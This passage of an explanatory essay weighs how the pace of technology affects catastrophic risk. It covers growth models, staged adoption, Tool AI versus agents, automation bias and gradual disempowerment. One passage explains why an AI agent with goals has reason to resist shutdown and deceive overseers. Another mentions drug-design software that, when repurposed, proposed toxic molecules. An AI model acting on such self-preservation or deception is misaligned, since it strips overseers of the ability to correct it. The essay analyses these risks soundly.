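Whether people take that opportunity depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer, measured by a number called γ. When people are fairly poor, they value consumption so much that they sacrifice none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share of their consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets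 curve", after a similar curve the economist Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and many estimates put it there.

They simulate a world in which the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival in this world is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, a gain that a modest policy failure could cancel.

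### Safety measures on their own timetable

Acceleration helps in this way only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, or if policy adjusts to the new pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which neither happens. Danger grows with technology as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while protective policies and tools divide the danger by (1 + t)² regardless of how fast technology advances. If k is 0.5, the total risk is finite, and civilisation has about a 13.5 percent chance of surviving forever. If faster technology raises k to 1.5, the total risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

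A world of narrow tools is more like this example than like the main model, in which a planner adjusts policy continuously and with no delay. Tools would speed up the discovery of harms more than the political response to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing technology could reduce total risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough. They also cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

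The planner also has no rivals. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the model, one reader objected that states, however rich, pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also says that a lack of coordination could keep the Kuznets curve from turning down.

History offers some support to both sides. Rich countries stopped making CFCs well before poorer ones had to, as the wealth argument predicts. The world's stock of nuclear warheads also rose and then fell as countries grew richer, from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. But the fall came with arms-control agreements and the end of the Cold War, so rising incomes seem unlikely to have been the main cause. Greater wealth seems to lead people to reduce the dangers of pollution more readily than those of rivalry.

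### Adopting slowly in order to learn

The strongest economic case for slowness is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be very harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to go back.

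Nobody knows at the start whether this disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that it ever will. A sensible planner therefore starts with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and adds others as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever come is initially 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Twenty years without a disaster lower the estimated chance to about 8 percent, and forty years lower it to about 3 percent. If the new technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

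If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, the best plan takes almost 60 years. The wait is longer for a better technology because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. And if its benefits keep growing quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of their total value. This result holds only where the possible damage is larger than what the technology produces. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

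Private firms in this model adopt new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They can also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation made with AI, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

Their planner learns just by waiting, at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They recognise that early use might instead help people learn, in which case holding back would also delay learning. Learning by waiting has another weakness, because a period without bad news is informative only if the harm would have appeared by then and someone is looking for it. Someone reassured by the long silence about CFCs would have been most confident just before the warning came in 1974.

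Gan's model of research time describes a laboratory developing general AI, so its numbers don't apply to narrow tools, but its logic does. Delay reduces danger only if people use it to build protection, and how much it helps depends on how productive safety research is. Gan writes that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of risk. In the paper's scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety before resuming development can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Those figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

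Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is not dangerous, which removes the main drawback of waiting in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Waiting to adopt a new food additive does little harm if the existing ones are safe, but it is dangerous to delay a technology that would make nuclear weapons less likely to go off by mistake.

### How much danger prosperity can justify

Even if faster growth raises the risk of catastrophe, people might accept some risk to become richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much. In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year it is used. He says he made up the risk figure and aims to show what the answer depends on.

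The rule is to keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. That ratio is 10. An average American today values a year of life at about six years' consumption, so the value can rise by 4 before use should stop. If γ is 1, this value rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent a year, and the total risk of extinction over those years is about one in three.

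| Value of γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, and the best choice in all three cases is not to use the AI. Jones finds an important exception if the technology also cures diseases. People might then reasonably accept much more danger, because the technology that puts their lives at risk could also lengthen them.

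In both models, a high γ means that people who already have plenty gain little from more consumption. Jones concludes that they should refuse large gambles, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner see a reason for optimism because they expect these people to spend more on safety. The conclusions are compatible if a society can buy safety with its new wealth, an option that Jones's simple model leaves out.

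Jones's argument is also about when to stop, and it has little bearing on how fast to go before then, because each step towards a given level of consumption carries the same risk at any speed. Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, describes an even starker case for stopping. He supposes that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has become much better at preventive policing and global governance. An invention that let almost anyone destroy a city might have this effect. He compares research to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which represents such an invention.

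No technology has yet been a black ball for humanity as a whole, although *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) suggests that European ocean-going ships and weapons were something like one for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. If one transition in the earlier illustration were certain to be ruinous, both paths would end in disaster, the fast one sooner. Pace would matter only if governments could use the extra years to build the institutions Bostrom describes. He acknowledges that these would involve a great deal of surveillance, which has its own dangers.

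### How much haste adds to the risk of each transition

Much of the disagreement is about how strongly the hazard depends on the speed of technological change. Later in their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this dependence by multiplying the hazard, which already depends on the level of technology, by speed^ζ. A faster society gets through each transition in less time, so the total risk of a transition is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk at any speed. Faster transitions are safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. If a tenfold acceleration doubles the risk of each transition, ζ is about 1.3. The two paths in the illustration carry equal risk when ζ is about 1.45.

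The table applies this to the same ten transitions and also includes the smaller acceleration of 1.5 to 3 times that seems plausible with narrow tools.

| Total risk (illustration) | Original pace | 1.5 times as fast | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste has no effect (ζ = 1) | 14% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold speed doubles transition risk (ζ ≈ 1.3) | 14% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Transition risk rises in proportion to speed (ζ = 2) | 14% | 13% | 17% | 41% |

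In the last row, the safest pace is about 1.4 times the original. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reach a similar but more general conclusion in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*: the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation. Speeding up can therefore reduce risk up to some pace and increase it beyond that.

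The answer also depends on how dangerous the world already is. If state risk were 0.01 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, total risk would be about 6 percent on the slow path and nearly 10 percent on the path that is ten times faster but has double the transition risk. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the main danger should therefore be more willing to accept faster technological change than someone who thinks the worst dangers will come from technologies not yet invented.

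With good policy, faster technological change can lower total risk. In the 2024 model, a brief acceleration does so once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 if β and γ are both 2. But this result relies on safety measures that protect against several experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases, where one monitoring system can cover every laboratory in a city. Protective equipment is not shared in this way because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared measures.

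We can't get direct evidence on ζ for existential catastrophes, because humanity has survived every transition so far. Smaller accidents give some idea of what haste does. In April 1955 the American government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on the day researchers announced its trial results. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines also moved quickly, but mainly by overlapping steps instead of skipping checks. Uber saved time in a dangerous way when it disabled the emergency brake on its test car. These few cases can't establish a general relation, but they suggest that the danger depends on how people save time.

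Narrow tools offer some reason for hope, because a tool that analyses test results in an hour instead of a month saves time without removing the test. But under competition, a firm may use the saved time to release its product earlier instead of testing it more thoroughly. War is probably the worst case, since two states that could adjust peacefully to a shift of power over twenty years may fight if the shift takes five.

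If technological progress speeds up by up to threefold, ζ seems most likely to be somewhat above 1 in fields where regulators can still hold back a product, and much higher in military competition. Faster progress would then probably lower total risk a little in medicine or clean energy but raise it in weapons, a difference that an average across all technology would hide.

### Order instead of pace

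Governments rarely choose the pace of technology as a whole, but they can fund one kind of research and restrict another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. Researchers call this differential technological development.

Suppose one of the ten transitions on the fast path brings a protective technology that halves the risk of every later transition. The total risk is about 10.5 percent, as before, if that transition comes last, but about 6.3 percent if it comes first. This reduction of about 4 percentage points is slightly larger than the gain from moving ten times as fast in the original illustration, and it doesn't require a change in the overall pace.

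Spending more on safety can have a similar effect. In the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant suggests giving safety a larger share of resources while growth stays the same, and thinks most people worried about existential risk already try to do this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses earlier growth models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technologies. In Jones's version, growth competes with safety for the same inventors but isn't harmful in itself.

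Acemoglu and Lensman show how a government might change the order in which industries adopt a technology. Taxing its use at the same rate in every industry delays adoption but doesn't change the order, because the firms that expect the least damage to themselves still adopt first. A "regulatory sandbox" lets sectors with little potential for social harm adopt freely and makes the others wait. Regulators need to know roughly where the harm would be greatest, but not exactly how large it would be.

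People often don't know in advance whether a technology will raise or lower risk. CFCs, for example, looked like a safety technology at first. Some tools can be protective or dangerous depending on how they are used. The satellites that let governments verify a treaty also help them find a rival's missiles. A competitor may also develop a technology that others have held back from, in which case their restraint affects who has it more than when it arrives.

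Biologists put protection first in the 1970s. After they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, leading researchers called in 1974 for a voluntary halt to some experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The American government issued guidelines the following year. The feared accidents did not happen, and many of the experiments proved less dangerous than people had thought, so nobody can say how much risk the safeguards removed. But the delay was short, and the field then grew quickly. It helped that few laboratories could do the work and that most depended on public money, which gave governments an easy way to enforce the rules.

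## What human control of the tools prevents and what it does not

Biologists were able to halt some of their experiments in 1974 because they decided when each one ran. Several researchers want people to keep similar control over AI by setting its goals and being able to switch it off. In a world of narrow tools, people have this control by definition, and it removes some serious dangers. But people may keep using a harmful technology even when they can stop. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for seventy years, though they could have stopped adding the lead at any time.

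### The case for keeping AI a tool

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AI systems by three properties: how independently they act, how many kinds of task they can handle, and how well they do them. He wants governments to stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people, mainly by capping the computing power used to train and run a system. He calls systems without that combination Tool AI. Examples include AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players and is extremely good at that one task, and bots that bid in online auctions, which act independently but have little ability. Tool AI also includes general systems that answer questions without acting on the answers.

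In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre sets two requirements for meaningful human control. People must stay closely involved in what a system does and keep the important decisions for themselves. If a system acts on its own, its makers must guarantee limits on its actions, give the probability of a failure and justify that figure, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Programmers can already prove mathematically that a short program has some simple property. Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove that the off switch of a much larger system always works, though he calls this very ambitious. Even with such a proof, the owner may not want to stop the system.

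*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. If a biologist asked whether a compound damages the liver, the system would give a probability and its reasons, but it would not order the next test. Because a forecast can affect the world, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote, the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist.

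An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. It may also have a reason to deceive people who might switch it off. A tool without goals has neither reason, so its owners can correct a bad design once they notice the problem. This is the greatest benefit of control, but it is still a hope for Scientist AI, because the 2025 paper is a research plan and much of it concerns how to stop goals from emerging by accident during training.

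In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published a scenario for 2035 in which people get most of the benefits of general AI from advanced tools. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who wrote it, reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred this future, at least for the near term. They presented the scenario as a starting point for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". The experts were a sympathetic group, and their preference is weak evidence about how safe such a world would be.

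Another advantage is that rulers and companies would still depend on workers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp as head of a new German government. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days.

One person's refusal rarely achieves as much. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded a Chinese army near Beijing, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced and later imprisoned him, and his army took part in the crackdown.

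Narrow tools can also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 employees and even more informers, in a country of 16 million. Software that transcribes telephone calls and recognises faces could do much of their listening and watching. If a tenth as many people could run the system, a government could choose them more carefully and pay them better. Their power to refuse would still protect the public more than if AI could replace the police altogether, but that protection would weaken as the tools improved.

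Aguirre writes that having such powerful tools suddenly, "without much time for society to adapt", brings serious risks, and he calls the tools only "(probably, in principle) manageable". He expects them to impersonate people, displace workers, manipulate users, and give many people skilled and loyal help that once only rich organisations could buy. His optimism depends on the tools staying about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, and on people having the will and coordination to manage them. Rapid technological change would probably break the first condition within a few years, and the second is hard to meet when the people who direct the tools are rivals.

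### Control of a tool and control of the result

Suppose two rival companies or states each have a new tool. Each can either rush it into use or introduce it slowly, which leaves time for testing and for other people to adapt.

| Gains to each rival (illustration) | B goes slowly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

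If rival B goes slowly, rival A gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by going slowly. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by going slowly. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 2, although both could have had 3 by going slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival controls its own tool perfectly, but neither controls the result, because it depends on what both of them do.

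Better control of the tools can make the outcome worse. Suppose the tools are unreliable, and accidents reduce a rival's payoff by 1.5 on average if it rushes. Rushing then yields 2.5 against a slow rival and 0.5 against one that also rushes. Going slowly yields more in both cases, so both rivals go slowly and get 3 each. If engineers make the tools perfectly reliable, both rush and get 2 each. But if accidents had reduced the payoff by only 0.5, both would have rushed anyway, and perfect reliability would have raised their payoffs from 1.5 to 2. Reliability is most likely to make the outcome worse where fear of accidents was the main reason rivals went slowly.

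Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly may be able to cooperate. Each can go slowly until the other rushes, then rush in every later round. Let D be the value each side puts on the next round relative to the present one. Going slowly is then worth 3/(1 − D) in total, and being the first to rush is worth 4 + 2D/(1 − D), so going slowly is at least as good if D is 0.5 or more. Faster technological change can lower D, because a rival that expects to win a decisive lead in one round has little to fear from punishment in the next. Each side must also be able to tell when the other is rushing, which is harder with software than with factories.

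A government can solve the problem within its own country by fining each rival more than 1 for rushing, since both then do better by going slowly. No authority can impose such a fine on powerful states.

In the illustration, a company profits by rushing ahead of a careful rival, but this does not always happen. Uber suspended its tests after the 2018 crash and sold its self-driving unit two years later. Companies that rush lose money most reliably when the harm is visible, quick and easy to trace to one company.

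### What would change if the tools were less controllable

Human control of the tools helps laws mainly at the last step, when companies have to comply. Once governments ordered companies to take lead out of petrol and stop making CFCs, the companies were able to do so. Some technologies can't be withdrawn like this. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads spread across northern Australia, and no law could bring them back. Software that copied itself from one computer to another could cause the same problem. Narrow tools that people can stop would avoid it, but control would not have revealed the danger of CFCs any sooner or made governments act faster on lead.

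Less controllable tools would probably displace fewer workers. If a translation tool unpredictably reverses the meaning of one sentence in fifty, a publisher needs a translator to check all of its work. If it does so once in a million sentences, the publisher may not need a translator. AT&T could replace its operators because mechanical switches connected calls dependably. Unreliable tools would also hurt customers, as well as workers whose jobs would be easier with good tools.

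The effect on social norms is mixed. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day of its release because users had got it to post racist messages. A political campaign is unlikely to use a chatbot that might insult voters, so unreliability limits persuasion by organisations with a reputation to protect. It limits fraudsters much less, because they lose little if a cloned voice sounds odd in one call out of ten. Control also lets a company remove a harmful feature from every user's phone overnight, which was impossible with printed pamphlets, but only if the company wants to remove it. The people who had full control of German radio in March 1933, for example, used it to destroy a democracy.

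Human control makes accidental war less likely. A warning system that officers can question and override is safer than one that launches missiles by itself. But deliberate war may become more likely, because armies gain more from weapons they can direct precisely. At Loos in September 1915, the British released chlorine gas when there was little wind, and some of it drifted back over their own trenches. Gas that went only where generals wanted would have been a greater military advantage, and governments might have been less willing in 1925 to ban its use in war. A declining state also has more reason to attack early if its rival is about to acquire reliable weapons, because these would add more to the rival's strength than unreliable ones.

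### How well people oversee automated advice

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* calls for people to have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide, forbid and override AI. A law can give an official the authority, but the capacity depends on time and skill, and recent experiments suggest that overseers often have too little of either.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 2025), 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without advice from a narrow AI tool. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon estimates that had been right, at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious.

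Chatbots can mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, who had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Doctors who could consult unaltered advice from a chatbot scored 85 percent on average. For the other doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases, and the average score fell to 73 percent. The trial was small, and because every doctor had the same time limit, it cannot show how much the limit affected the scores.

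People who rely on a tool may also lose the skill they need to oversee it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced a tool for spotting growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found such growths in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 percent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

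In a randomised experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, then tested what they had learned (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most.

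Soldiers may have little time to check a tool's output. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot battery, a narrow tool under human direction, classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to make the final decision, and they fired, killing both men on board. They could have held their fire, but the British inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

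Faster technology gives overseers more to check. An official who reviews 100 recommendations in an eight-hour day has nearly five minutes for each. If better tools triple the number, she has about a minute and a half. Her agency could hire two more reviewers, but then the tools would save it less money.

Other tools could ease this problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would calculate the chance that another system's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the chance were too high. Similarly, a second tool might pick out the 20 most doubtful of the official's 300 recommendations, leaving her 24 minutes for each. This works only if the second tool detects the first one's mistakes, which it may fail to do if both were trained on the same flawed data.

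### Whether obedient tools make misuse easier

A tool that reliably follows instructions will also follow those of people with harmful aims. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that someone who wants to cause a catastrophe with AI needs a system that behaves predictably, because a complicated plan would otherwise fail. They add that a very capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might be able to refuse, much as a chemist might refuse to make a weapon. A system without goals of its own can't do this. Making AI less agentic therefore lowers the risk that it will act against people, but removes one possible obstacle to misuse.

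This argument concerns general AI far more capable than any narrow tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a milder form of the trade-off might exist for current systems. But they note that agency makes the misuse of less capable AI more severe, because an agent can keep pursuing a harmful objective by itself. A narrow tool helps with only part of a plan, and people must do the rest.

A tool under human control can still do an important part of a harmful task. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software that their company used to design medicines. The software normally penalised toxic molecules. When they changed it to favour toxicity, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be deadlier. They did not make any of the molecules,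 and a poisoner would still have needed laboratory skills, equipment and ingredients to do so.

Aguirre points out that a rich criminal could already hire a team of chemists, but would have to persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A loyal tool makes that persuasion unnecessary for whatever part of the work it does. Companies and governments would then have to prevent misuse by deciding who may use the tool. Aguirre wants strict limits on publishing powerful models, since anyone with a copy can usually remove the safeguards. He accepts that this conflicts with the aim of spreading power, and suggests public or non-profit ownership of some AI as a partial remedy.

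Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about social measures than about purely technical ones. Independent risk assessments, customer identity checks, clear liability rules and a slower race between developers can all reduce misuse without making a system harder for its owner to control. These measures suit narrow tools well, because a regulator can more easily judge who needs software that designs molecules than who needs a general assistant.

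### Gradual disempowerment while people still work

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence over their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, competition would push institutions to use it instead. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. People might approve of each step because it made something faster or cheaper.

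The argument is much weaker while human labour is still necessary. When tools speed up most of a process, the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck, and people who do scarce and necessary work can bargain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stays narrow, that progress stops short of machines that could replace nearly everyone.

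A partial version could still occur if the necessary workers became a small group. Oil-producing countries are a rough comparison, because a small part of the population can earn most of the government's revenue. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that narrow tools would threaten democracy most where democratic institutions were already weak.

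Institutions might also hand over decisions to keep up with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites an account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are quicker. High-frequency trading already works this way with simple programs, and a firm that asked a person to approve every trade would lose business to faster firms.

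The AI researcher Paul Christiano worried in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes this worry, which applies to narrow tools, among earlier accounts of a slow catastrophe. For example, the maker of an AI companion can measure how long people talk to it more easily than whether they have become lonelier. Every tool can do what its owner asked while the overall result moves away from what people want.

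People can take back control as long as they can still do the work themselves. The Polish clinics could stop using their tool tomorrow, although their doctors might need time to regain lost skills. In a field where nobody under fifty had ever worked without tools, switching them off could cause so much disruption that no manager would risk it.

### From tools to agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a world of tools would not last. He gave two reasons. First, a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that acts alone, so owners who remove the person gain an advantage. Second, a system that chooses which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem can learn and think more effectively than one that answers only the questions people give it.

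Bengio and colleagues offer a possible answer to the second reason. They think probabilistic predictions can show which experiment would be most informative, so scientific discovery would not require an agent. They have no technical answer to the first reason. In their view, competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and only global coordination can change that.

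"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" explains how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The person would ask it what to do next to reach some goal, follow the advice, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the asking and reporting. Designing an AI as a tool therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain one.

As the tools improve, the steps still done by people take up a larger share of the total time, so the incentive to remove people grows. Letting the tools act without approval can then save more time than making them faster.

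The record in software largely supports Gwern. Within a few years, programmers went from autocomplete to agents that finish whole tasks, and Demirer and colleagues found that the more autonomous products generated more code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. The longest 0.1 percent of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

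Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong, which may be a better use of their attention. Anthropic sells this agent, and the figures may not apply to hospitals or armies, because programmers can usually undo a mistake. But people gave up close control voluntarily within months because it saved them time. By September 2026, incidents with autonomous agents were serious enough for the United States and China to announce a channel for discussing them.

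Gwern's argument is less convincing where speed matters little or the law requires a person. Biologists have little to gain from a protein predictor that acts alone. Autopilots have landed passenger planes since the 1960s, yet regulators still require two pilots on large airliners. An airline would save money by flying with one pilot, but the rule applies to all airlines, so none can gain this advantage over its competitors.

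There seems to be little demand for an equally firm rule on AI agents, even among people who worry about AI. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's announcement of its scenario reported that only one of the 39 people in his Effective Altruism Forum survey had voted to ban agents. The option implied a permanent ban, and a temporary one might have won more support. One of the project's organisers replied that experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare and let it decide later whether to build general AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, Aguirre recommends purpose-built tools, backed by liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

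The closest existing equivalent to the two-pilot rule is the EU's AI Act. From December 2027, it will require companies to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but only for uses that the law classes as high-risk. The requirement doesn't apply to military systems, where a few seconds' advantage may matter most.
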